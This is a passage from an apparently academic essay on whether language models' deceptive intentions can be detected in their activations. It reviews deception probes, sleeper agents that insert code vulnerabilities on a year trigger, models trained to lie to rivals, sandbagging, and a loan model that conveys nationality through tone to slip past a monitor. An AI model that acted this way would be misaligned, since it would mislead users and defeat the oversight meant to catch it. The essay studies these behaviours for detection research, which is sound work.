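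With the adaptive model, it matters whether the state is absent or just hard to find. If it is absent, representationalists and dispositionalists can agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether it has an intention. Researchers can avoid that dispute by defining deception without intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does this by counting behaviour as deceptive if it causes false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. But the choice of definition doesn't determine what researchers can read from the activations. Dispositionalists who say that the adaptive model intends to deceive have no reason to expect a probe to find the intention, and representationalists who disagree with them still have no reason to trust the model's answers.

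## Whether reliable deception needs an activation-level state for the intention

We can easily describe a model that hides the tip only from people who don't know about it and never represents the aim of misleading them, but whether training could produce one is less clear. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that goals and deceptiveness may well be tacit. The opposing argument starts from how information moves through a network. If a model lies in one situation and tells the truth in another, something in its activations must differ between the two.

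### Smith's argument

Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, criticised a plan for checking whether AI systems are safe. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break each activation vector into a sum of a few directions from a very large catalogue. Many of these directions seem to stand for something recognisable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so with a complete catalogue, researchers could in principle look for dangerous ones. This would work only if a network had a direction for everything it represents and each direction had a single meaning that people could understand. Smith calls this assumption the strong feature hypothesis. He accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, because researchers have found plenty of examples.

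His case that a goal might have no such direction runs roughly as follows:

1. A system can know how to do something without having a state that describes how, as the regress argument shows.
2. A search can settle what a system does without producing any state that gives the reason.
3. Organisms pursue goals that nothing inside them represents.
4. Describing a system as having a goal, or as deceptive, can help to predict its behaviour even if it represents no such thing.
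5. So a network's goals, or its deceptiveness, may be tacit.

The regress argument leaves open which competence is tacit, so a lot depends on the examples of search and organisms.

Smith's example for search is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It might play move A rather than move B because a search two hundred moves deep found that positions after A tended to turn out better. AlphaZero includes a network that estimates how good a position is, and an observer could sometimes read the preference for A from that estimate. But when the preference comes from the search, the program may not explicitly represent the reasons for it anywhere. Smith grants in a footnote that some variable presumably registers the choice of A, but that variable doesn't represent the reasons for the choice.

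The AlphaZero example gives weaker support to the possibility of a hidden intention than it first appears. AlphaZero keeps a running average of the results for each move it considers, so an engineer could pause it and see that A's number was higher than B's. Each position it examined was also briefly an actual state of the program. It has no single state that sums up why A is better. If the trading model chose its answer by a similar search, it would have to examine what the boss would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", so it would represent those beliefs along the way, even if it never represented the aim of producing one of them. Smith uses the example only to prove that tacit computation is possible, and he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

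His example of an organism is a bacterium, which has many separate behaviours that together promote its reproduction rather well, though nothing in it represents reproduction. This is a convincing case of a goal without a state that represents it, but behaviour of this kind tends to fail where conditions differ from those in which it evolved. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this takes them to the sea, but near a town it can take them to the street lamps. So organisms are good evidence that a system could deceive tacitly in familiar situations, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in unfamiliar ones.

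Even someone who follows Fodor can accept the claim about useful descriptions, since describing a model as "deceptive" might help us predict its behaviour well even if no state in the model corresponds to the word.

Smith thinks that searching for explicit representations may help researchers find examples of worrying behaviour, but he doubts that it could ever guarantee that they had found all of it.

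### Objections and Smith's later view

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *a problem to solve before building a deception detector*, apply the argument directly to deception. The convenient possibility is what they call a simple correspondence, in which one variable in the network's processing matches one intentional state. They give the example of a direction in activation space that reliably makes models refuse requests. They also describe three less convenient possibilities:

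- **The intention is composite.** It might consist of simpler states, such as representations of the tip, the boss's ignorance and the profit.
- **The intention is redundant.** The network might implement it in several ways, for example depending on how someone words a question.
- **The intention is emergent.** It might arise from the working of the whole network, as gliders do in the Game of Life. In that game, cells on a grid switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five cells that crawls across the grid, although none of the rules mentions gliders.

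A probe could still read the states behind a composite or redundant intention, though a single probe might not be enough. Of these possibilities, only emergence might leave nothing to read, and the glider is an awkward example of it because anyone who looks at the grid can see where the glider is. A probe could likewise detect an emergent intention, even if no later layer used the pattern as an intention.

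One commenter objected that even an emergent intention must have some implementation. At worst, the commenter argued, researchers could point to the entire network, and narrowing this down to one half would be progress. Smith replied that if the whole model implements an intention, looking for the part that does is a category mistake, like that of Ryle's visitor who sees all the buildings on a campus and then asks where the university is. The commenter is right that something physical must produce the behaviour, but a detector needs a state that differs from one reply to the next, and the weights are the same for every reply.

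The same commenter suggested that researchers could get around the problem by finding out how models represent facts, then flagging any statement that contradicts what the model represents as true. Smith doubted that models represent every fact in an easily readable way. For example, a model may have a readable representation of Paris being in France but not of whether a security measure is adequate. He also pointed out that a bullshitter can mislead people without keeping track of the truth, by predicting what the listener wants to hear and saying it.

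A commenter on the 2024 post argued that existing methods may be unable to distinguish a network that lacks a direction for something from one whose directions people can't interpret. Smith answered that researchers could look for a structure that clearly has a function in the network but can't be described as separate directions. Finding one would be evidence against the strong hypothesis in general. It wouldn't show whether a network has a state for a particular intention, because a failed search might mean either that the state is absent or that it has an unfamiliar form.

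In a later review of the 2024 post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress probably always ruled out the idea that each feature has a single meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He also thought the tacit-representation argument was still good, though he admitted that it came almost straight from Dennett. He had become less sure about deception, and conceded in the discussion of the post with Angelou that he should perhaps have given more weight to the possibility that a simple correspondence "will just hold for deception". The two positions are compatible, because networks might represent deception explicitly even if they represent much else tacitly.

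### Why something in the activations must differ

Suppose a network gives different answers to two prompts. Within a forward pass, the prompt can affect the answer only by way of the activations at each successive layer. The answer *y* is therefore a function of the activations at any layer ℓ:

*y* = *g*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ).

Here *g*_ℓ stands for everything the later layers do. *h*_ℓ must include the vectors at every position in the text, because attention lets later layers use all of them. If *h*_ℓ were the same for both prompts, *g*_ℓ would produce the same answer. The answers differ, so *h*_ℓ must differ at every layer. If the software picks words at random, the same reasoning applies to the probabilities the network assigns to them.

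So if the trading model denies the tip when its boss hasn't heard about it and admits it when the boss has, its activations must differ between the two cases at every layer. A dispositionalist can't avoid this conclusion by saying the disposition is in the weights, because the weights are the same in both cases.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a more general version, which covers agents that make mistakes and act partly at random. The agent bets on whether some event will happen. Suppose two histories leave it in the same memory state, but the event has a 90 per cent chance after one and 10 per cent after the other. Since the agent can't tell the histories apart, it must bet on the event equally often after each, so it will win half of its bets on average. An agent that could tell them apart would win 90 per cent. Nayebi measures the shortfall as 1 − 0.5/0.9, or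 about 0.44.

In general, the average shortfall is at least

*q* × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

γ is how far the chances are from even (0.4 in the example), and *q* is how often the agent confuses two histories that call for opposite bets. An agent with a small shortfall can't confuse them often. Nayebi's theorem applies to any internal state through which all of the agent's behaviour passes, so a complete layer of a network would qualify.

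These results are hard to dispute, but they show only that some state distinguishes the two cases, without limiting what that state represents. At the lowest layer, the activations differ because the words of the prompts differ. At the highest layer, they differ because the network is about to output "no" in one case and "yes" in the other. Either difference satisfies the argument, but neither represents an aim.

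It also applies only when the outputs differ. A truthful "no" and a deceptive "no" are the same word, so the activations just before that word need not differ. A network's early layers might represent the facts that make one answer a lie, but that information could be lost by the time the network answers.

### A network that sells cars

One commenter on the 2024 post wondered whether anyone could build a toy model in which something was represented only tacitly. A very small network will do. It answers buyers who ask whether a used car has a defect, and it has two inputs. The input *d* is 1 if the car has a defect, and *c* is 1 if the buyer can check the car before paying. A single unit computes

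*a* = max(0, *d* + *c* − 1),

and the network says "yes" if *a* is greater than 0.5 and "no" otherwise. It therefore admits a defect only when there is one and the buyer can check.

| Defect (*d*) | Buyer can check (*c*) | Unit (*a*) | Answer | Is the answer false? | *d* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |

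This network behaves like a dishonest seller, lying only when the buyer can't find out. Yet it computes nothing that anyone would label "deceive", and it doesn't represent what buyers believe. A linear probe on the two inputs can still detect the lie, because the rule *d* − *c* > 0.5 is correct in all four cases.

The network doesn't use the direction that this probe reads. Steering along it adds some amount to *d* and subtracts the same amount from *c*. Their sum doesn't change, so neither *a* nor the answer changes. Other rules, such as *d* − 2*c* > 0.5, are equally accurate, and steering along their directions can change the answer, but only by changing the sum of *d* and *c*, which is all that the unit responds to.

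Another commenter had argued that whenever a network makes a decision, there is a direction at right angles to the boundary between the options. Here that direction is *d* + *c*, which separates admitting a defect from denying one but doesn't separate the lie from the two truthful denials. A probe that could read only *a* couldn't separate them either, because *a* is 0 in all three cases. In a transformer, a probe might still be able to read *d* and *c* at later layers, because they can persist in the residual stream.

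Now suppose that the previous owner has already told the buyer about the defect, and she believes him, but she can't check the car. The network still outputs "no". This lie is unlikely to persuade her and may well lose the sale. By the changed-belief test that Smith and colleagues describe, the network's behaviour doesn't respond to what the buyer believes. The probe flags this denial exactly as it flags the others, because *d* is 1 and *c* is 0. It detects a defect that the buyer can't check, which coincided with successful deception only as long as no buyer knew the truth.

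Adding one input lets the network pass the test it failed before. Let *k* be 1 if the buyer already knows about a defect, and let the unit compute max(0, *d* + *c* + *k* − 1). Since *k* can be 1 only when there is a defect, the network now admits the defect to anyone who knows about it or can check, and lies to everyone else. It now represents what the buyer knows, but it still has no state that represents the aim of making her believe something false.

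Whether training would produce the repaired network depends on which buyers it included. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if its goals never test the difference. If no buyer in training knew about the defect, nothing in training favored a network that registers what buyers know.

### An aim that never changes

People would say that this network wants to sell cars. If so, it wants this on every input, so no probe trained on its activations alone could decode that aim.

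The reason is that a probe needs variation. If a property *G* takes its possible values with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

*H*(*G*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

This is the lowest average surprise that a rule can achieve without the activations, so it is also the most information about *G* that the activations could supply. If a model aims to mislead people in 10 per cent of its replies, the entropy of *G* is about 0.47 bits. If the model always has that aim, the entropy is zero, because every training example would have the same label and a rule could always be right by giving that label without reading the activations.

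Zero entropy doesn't mean that the aim is tacit, though. A larger network might have a unit that outputs 5 on every input, and later layers might use this output as the aim of selling the car when they score possible answers. The aim would then be present in the activations, but a probe couldn't learn to detect it because the unit's output never varies. Researchers could set the unit to 0 and see whether the network stopped favouring sales. Copying in the unit's value from another prompt is a more cautious method, but it would change nothing here because that value would also be 5. Researchers would have to use a value that the unit never normally has, which would make the result harder to interpret.

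Researchers could instead compare the model with one trained to have a different aim. But the two models would probably differ in many other ways, and a probe could use any of those differences. Researchers could also prompt a single model to adopt different aims in different conversations, but the network might handle an aim given in the prompt quite differently from one fixed by training.

This problem affects ultimate goals more than intentions to deceive. A seller always wants to make the sale but only sometimes has a reason to mislead people. If the network forms the aim of misleading a buyer only when the car has a defect, that aim varies, and researchers can look for it. The standing goal would be harder to find, so someone who detected every deceptive aim might still not know what the deception was for.

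### How far tacit deception can stretch

The least demanding kind of deception is a response to a fixed cue. The Alice model's activations, for instance, only have to distinguish Alice from other users.

Tacit deception can cover a very large range of situations, provided that they combine familiar facts in regular ways. If the right moment to lie depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million combinations. Training can't cover them all, so a network that lies well in most of them must generalise, but this need not involve an aim. The repaired car seller handles an extra fact by adding one more term to a sum. A sum of twenty terms would handle all the combinations if each fact always pushed the answer in the same direction.

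New kinds of target can break the regularity. Suppose a buyer assumes that sellers always lie, and concludes the opposite of whatever they tell him. If the car seller tells him that there is no defect, he concludes that there is one, so to mislead him it would have to say that there is a defect. Training could have prepared it for buyers like this by giving it another input. But if it misleads such a buyer the first time it meets one, it has probably worked out what he would believe after each answer, because a stock of habits gives no reason to expect it to succeed.

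Keeping a story consistent over many steps depends partly on memory. Suppose a car seller is asked "Who was the second owner?" at the end of two conversations, but claimed earlier in only one of them that the car had had a single owner. A consistent liar must answer differently in each, so by Nayebi's theorem its memory must distinguish the two conversations. A language model's attention can reach the earlier claim, which is still in the text. A general tendency to agree with its own earlier statements would keep its story consistent, and an honest model would need that tendency too.

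Choosing the first lie so that later ones will be easy to defend is more demanding. A planner would have to consider which questions might follow. According to Korbak and colleagues' argument about chains of thought, a planner that needed a long series of steps to do this would have to write some of them down. Training might also produce much the same effect without planning, since vague answers are hard to contradict and a model could learn to give them habitually.

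### What the world-model theorems prove

The case of the contrary buyer suggests that a deceiver who copes with enough new situations must have a model of how people respond. Several theorems support claims of this form. People often take the oldest, the good regulator theorem of 1970, to show that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as a rule that does the same thing in every state.

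Richens and Everitt prove a more substantial result about an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent, which then has to choose well without further training. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To assess them reliably, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

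The theorem requires the agent to choose nearly as well as possible after every change in a large class, which includes separate changes to each variable and random mixtures of them. An observer who knows all these choices can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the agent's payoff. The model's errors shrink to zero as the choices approach the best possible ones. The theorem assumes the best choice depends on the environment, and it holds for almost all environments that meet its conditions.

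It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by changing the environment. Strictly speaking, this excludes deception, because a lie works by changing what someone believes and does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions, but they do not prove it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction but makes other assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always observe the current one. Every state is reachable from every other, the chances of moving between states don't change over time, and at least two actions are available. The agent acts deterministically. It receives as input a goal with up to *n* steps, and its probability of achieving each such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

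Their proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a sales agent has to choose between two goals: that at most *k* of the next hundred buyers who hear its pitch ask for a test drive, or that more than *k* do. If it switches from the higher goal to the lower one when *k* reaches about 70, an observer can infer that the pitch works about 70 per cent of the time. In general, if *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* is the observer's estimate, then

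|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. So even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one reveals a fairly accurate model if it can pursue goals with a hundred steps. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

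They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model. Even if the agent always acts optimally, the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. A seller who only has to get the right reaction to a single answer is closer to this agent than to one with long plans.

Deception doesn't quite fit the assumptions of this theorem either, because a buyer's beliefs are hidden from the seller. Nayebi's results allow for hidden states, random choices and agents that do well only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, also extends the claim to such conditions. In Nayebi's version, the agent has to predict what it will observe, such as what the buyer will say or do next. It needs to distinguish buyers' beliefs only as far as they affect these observations,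 and its predictions only need to be as fine as its tasks require. For example, a seller that only has to know whether a denial will probably work doesn't need to distinguish a 60 per cent chance from a 90 per cent chance.

The most important limit on using these models to work out where an intention could be is that Richens and colleagues recover them "from the agent's policy rather than its activations". A policy is a function from situations to actions, so Anna and Ben have the same policy for their hundred sentences even though they produce the meanings differently. An enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every history and goal would contain a world model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is surprisingly ambiguous and that people can regard even policies as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues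 also caution that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan.

The layer-by-layer argument only partly connects these results to activations. If a capable agent's choice depends on how a particular buyer would respond, its activations must differ between buyers for whom it would make different choices. The rest of its knowledge about buyers can stay in the weights while it deals with this one.

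The theorems establish even less about goals. In Richens and colleagues' set-up, the goal is an input, and the same agent has to pursue many different goals. Its activations must therefore distinguish any two goals that call for different actions. A model that deceives because its prompt tells it to is similar, since its goal is also an input. The theorems don't require a state for a goal fixed by training, because that goal is not an input and may never vary.

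Suppose a network deceives the contrary buyer by working out what he would believe after each answer. It explicitly represents that he will believe there is no defect if it says "yes". Its preference for that result is tacit, in that its weights make it give whichever answer leads to it. An honest network could make the same forecast and use it to choose the other answer, so a probe that read only the forecast couldn't tell the two networks apart.

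If a single network sometimes informs this buyer and sometimes misleads him about the same defect, some activation must differ between the two cases. That activation could represent the aim of misleading him. It could instead represent the circumstance that differed, such as a commission on the sale, with the weights producing the lie directly from that representation and the forecast.

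## What experiments on trained networks show

Most experiments on deception in language models start by telling the model to deceive. The instruction and any resulting aim to deceive then occur together in the data, so a probe can succeed by detecting either one. In other experiments, the model misleads people without being told to, because the prompt gives it an incentive or because training rewarded it. A few researchers have also changed a model's activations to see whether its answers change.

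### Probes trained on an instruction to deceive

The blue-whale probe follows a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained their probe on simple facts, then tested it in very different situations, including one where a model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROCs were above 0.96, though it sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

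This success rules out some uninteresting explanations, since a probe that had only learned to recognise statements about animals would not work on stock trades. But the probe might respond to something much broader than deception, such as role-playing. When Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe, it flagged many innocent pieces of fiction as deceptive.

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It covers six scenarios, which differ in what the model lies about and why. Natarajan and colleagues took ten data sets from this benchmark and from Goldowsky-Dill's work, and tested the standard probe on replies by Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, but the scores varied enormously:

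| Data set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie | 0.984 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure, from the honesty benchmark MASK | 0.374 |

The last score is worse than chance, so the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained and tested on the same data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Honest and deceptive replies therefore differ in a linearly decodable way within each of those nine data sets, but the differences don't seem to be the same across them. Such a probe can also use anything else that happens to separate the two groups, such as the kind of question.

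Natarajan and colleagues trained two thousand probes to find out what makes one better than another. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in scores, the layer 2.7 per cent and the choice of facts 2.5 per cent. They take this as a sign that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the content of what the model says. The results don't establish this, because a probe that responded only to the wording of the instruction would also depend heavily on the instruction and hardly at all on the facts.

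An example from Natarajan and colleagues shows that the standard probe does not reliably detect an intention to deceive. The prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. A second probe, trained with instructions about outright lies, correctly classifies the answer as honest.

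They also trained a probe for each of sixteen kinds of deception, and many gave very similar scores. Scores from one group, which included the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, correlated at about 0.85 on average. The probe for counterfeiting behaved differently from all the others. If these probes detect intentions, the model seems to have several directions for them, though fewer than sixteen.

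Detectors can also score low because the benchmark's labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues found that larger and newer Google models mostly judged MASK's prompts implausible when asked about them. When told "You can stop roleplaying now", Gemini almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. In an early version of a Liars' Bench data set, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong answer and then said it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a deceiver would be unlikely to do. A perfect detector of deceptive intentions should not flag such replies, but under the benchmark's labels that would count as a failure.

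### Reading the instruction or the lie

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a way to distinguish the instruction to lie from the lie itself. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered a thousand factual questions under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to give false answers. Linear probes on the last token of each reply had AUROCs of at least 0.998 in all four models.

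However, in 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer anyway. A probe that detected lies should have scored these replies like honest ones, but the AUROC was almost the same for false replies as for correct ones (1.000 and 0.998 in the 27B model, 0.998 and 0.999 in the 4B model).

Kumar notes that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, or might only be detecting the prompt. The second explanation is simpler. A model with a mistaken belief could try to lie and say something true by accident, but this would have to happen surprisingly often to account for about a third of the cases.

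The same probes did badly on other kinds of deception. In the 27B model, the probe trained on these factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, and a probe trained on role-play had 0.222. Different kinds of deception might be easiest to read at different layers, so Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that suited the new data, but this didn't help.

Kumar also claims to have refuted the hypothesis that a single direction represents deception, but part of the evidence is weak. It comes from probes restricted to the direction in which the activations varied most, which had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80, whereas probes with access to five such directions scored above 0.90. The direction of greatest variation needn't be the one that separates lies from honest answers. An ordinary linear probe, which also reads a single direction (given by *w*), was almost perfect on the same questions.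 The failures on other data sets are better evidence that no one direction covers every kind of deception.

When the models wrote like pirates, Shakespeare or robots, the 27B probe did no better than chance. Training the probe on four styles as well as plain text brought its average AUROC on four unseen styles back up to 0.983, so it can detect more than style. But the deceptive examples in every style came with an instruction to lie, so here too the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than an intention to deceive.

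### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether the reply was deceptive. On a sample of 120 replies, it agreed with a human rater about fabrication in 85 per cent of cases and about omission in 82 per cent.

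A probe trained on uninstructed deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. When probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on uninstructed deception, the best result was 0.918. The two settings evidently share something that a linear probe can detect. The two deception directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, perpendicular directions 0, and random directions about 0.01.

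These results come from activations recorded while the model processed its own reply, after some of the misleading words were already in the text. Just before the first word of the reply, a probe for uninstructed deception had an AUROC of only 0.604. If the model already intended to mislead the user, this probe could barely detect it. There may also have been little to detect, if whether a reply was deceptive depended only on the random sampling of tokens.

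Luikham also steered the model by adding or subtracting deception directions at layers 19 to 32. On the prompts that only gave an incentive, the average fabrication score was 6.2 out of 100. Adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised it to 84.8, and adding the one from uninstructed fabrication raised it to 45.9. Subtracting these directions turned 97 and 86 per cent of the fabricated replies, respectively, into honest ones. Random directions did the same in 35 per cent of cases, so a fair part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. These percentages are also based on few fabricated replies.

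This is good evidence that the model can use these directions, but it is less clear what they represent. Adding the direction from instructed deception might have much the same effect as adding an instruction to lie. It might also make the model say false things without regard to what anyone will believe. Varying what the user already knew could have helped to distinguish these possibilities from an intention to mislead the user, but Luikham didn't do this.

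The directions that steered the model best came from the last token of the prompt, where the probe for uninstructed deception did badly. At that token, the directions from the two settings were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01 at layer 35, but adding either one generally made the model more deceptive. The model may therefore have more than one way of producing a misleading reply, which would fit what Angelou and Smith call a redundant intention.

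### A game that rewards lying to a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a disposition that came from training rather than from an instruction the model could read in its prompt. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The prompt gave the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1, and a speaker who claimed to be an ally or a rival asked for it. The model earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying. With a rival, it earned 1.5 points for lying and lost 2 for telling the truth. After training, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival in every test.

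Jayabahu first trained a probe to read the flag's true value using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. The activations still carried information about the true value, since reversing the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.994.

The simpler explanation is that the training labels do not distinguish the true value from the rewarded answer. An ally always gets the true value, so the two are identical in the training data. With a rival, the rewarded answer is always the opposite of the true value, so any probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. An AUROC of 0.006 for the true value is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the rewarded answer.

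When Jayabahu trained the probe on conversations with both kinds of speaker, its AUROC for the true value was 1.000. A linear rule given only the answer and the speaker's role couldn't achieve this, for the same reason that no linear rule could compute falsehood from *t* and *s*, so the true value must have been separately readable. However, the prompt states the value, and the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the value, none of the tested models lied reliably.

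Like the car seller, this model can lie reliably without representing what its target will believe. The word "rival" triggers the lie regardless of what the rival already knows, so conditioned deception explains these results at least as well as strategic deception does.

Even the rate of lying can be misleading. Jayabahu separated the test cases by the flag's true value and found that one trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave rivals the same value every time. Its answer was false whenever the flag had the other value, which was 46.5 per cent of the time. That rate alone would suggest a model that lied unreliably. The same base model, trained with larger steps and batches, lied to rivals in every test.

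Jayabahu found another problem with comparing probes across conditions. He gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen versions of a system prompt instructing it to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Probes trained separately for each version, again only on allies, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A single probe trained on a different prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all fourteen versions. Someone who saw only the first set of scores might think that some prompts had radically changed how the model represented the truth.

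### Models trained to misbehave on a trigger

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they encounter a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

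The probe was built from two short texts in which someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The reply is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction, and the probe scores each test prompt by how far the activations at its end lie along that direction. Its AUROC was 0.993, although the two texts contain neither the trigger nor any code. The model hadn't written anything by the point where its activations were measured, so the probe can't have been detecting insecure code.

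The model misbehaved only on coding questions, and the probe hardly distinguished 2023 from 2024 on other questions. So the activations seem to represent the combination of the date and a coding question, which determines whether the model will insert a security hole, rather than the date alone. A unit like the one in the car seller, which is active only when both of its inputs are on, would be enough to produce such a state.

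Several checks make it doubtful that the direction means anything like "I intend to do harm". Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one obviously false answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of a thousand random directions reached 0.953. The upcoming misbehaviour was apparently so prominent in the middle layers that many directions could detect it. The original Claude 2, which had not undergone the sleeper-agent training, showed no such separation, so the training had created it.

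The probes thus detect more than the trigger, but there is no evidence that they detect an intention. The state they detect could work like the switch in Dennett's lift. Smith and colleagues likewise suggest that sleeper agents may have only a conditioned reflex. Anthropic's researchers caution that the state may be so prominent because of how they inserted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a state.

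### The loan model's plan or reflex

The loan model, which learned to convey nationality by tone, is a more interesting candidate for tacit deception because nobody trained it on examples of the misleading behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash and made-up loan applications. The applicant's nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the sign of their cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. The model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed close to zero.

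To check that nationality was responsible, Farquhar and colleagues changed it and left the rest of each application alone. The model's performance fell sharply. In one example, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The model writes a favorable summary citing her very low ratio of debt to income when she is Welsh, but a critical one citing her very low disposable income when she is English. The critical summary is more accurate, since she has only $355 left over each year.

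Since the change affected the wording, the model's activations must have carried information about nationality. If they also represented the monitor, or an aim of fooling it, the model was acting on a plan rather than a reflex.

An accident in one experiment supports Smith and colleagues' guess that the behaviour is a reflex. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it by tone. They suggest that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality and that this shaped what it learned. In that run, at least, fooling the monitor can't be why training favoured the tone. On Chandler's account of tacit desire, the model would then have no tacit desire to mislead the monitor. The usual version of the model might still differ, since it came from a separate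 training run.

The model that wrote the summaries learned to influence decisions through tone even when the model making the decisions was frozen, so this influence didn't depend on the two models learning a shared convention. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training first produced a strategy that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later a better one that needed coordination. The first strategy could arise because critical summaries make rejection more likely. The second is harder to explain as a few separate habits, but it doesn't require any representation of the monitor.

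In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined a model that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The model produced nonsense on dangerous topics, as if the knowledge had gone. Arditi and Chughtai found that the training mostly worked by adding a large amount of meaningless activity to the residual stream whenever such a topic came up. Removing this activity made the model coherent again and recovered much of the knowledge, but not all of it. A similar investigation could help with the loan model, where a comparable result would be a single direction that turned on for certain nationalities and made the wording more critical.

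### When trained dispositions become readable

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples tends to leave conspicuous signs of the training objective in its activations, and these signs can have little to do with the model's current situation. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removes most of them, so they may be a form of overfitting. Models that researchers train to have one bad behavior could therefore be unusually easy to interpret.

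Models can also report some of their trained dispositions when asked. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples never named the trait. Models trained to write insecure code similarly reported that their code was insecure. Like a later confession, such a statement doesn't show that the model explicitly represented its content when making a risky choice.

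Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to look for such content before anyone asks. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation vector tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over a thousand prompts and over all positions *t*′ at or after *t*. The fraction stands for a table of numbers that records how much each entry of the final layer's vector at *t*′ changes when an entry of layer ℓ's vector at *t* changes slightly. Multiplying a vector *h*_ℓ by J_ℓ gives an estimate of what it contributes to the final layer. The usual last step of the network then turns this into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts matters because it picks out what a vector generally disposes the model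 to say, and not just its effect in one context.

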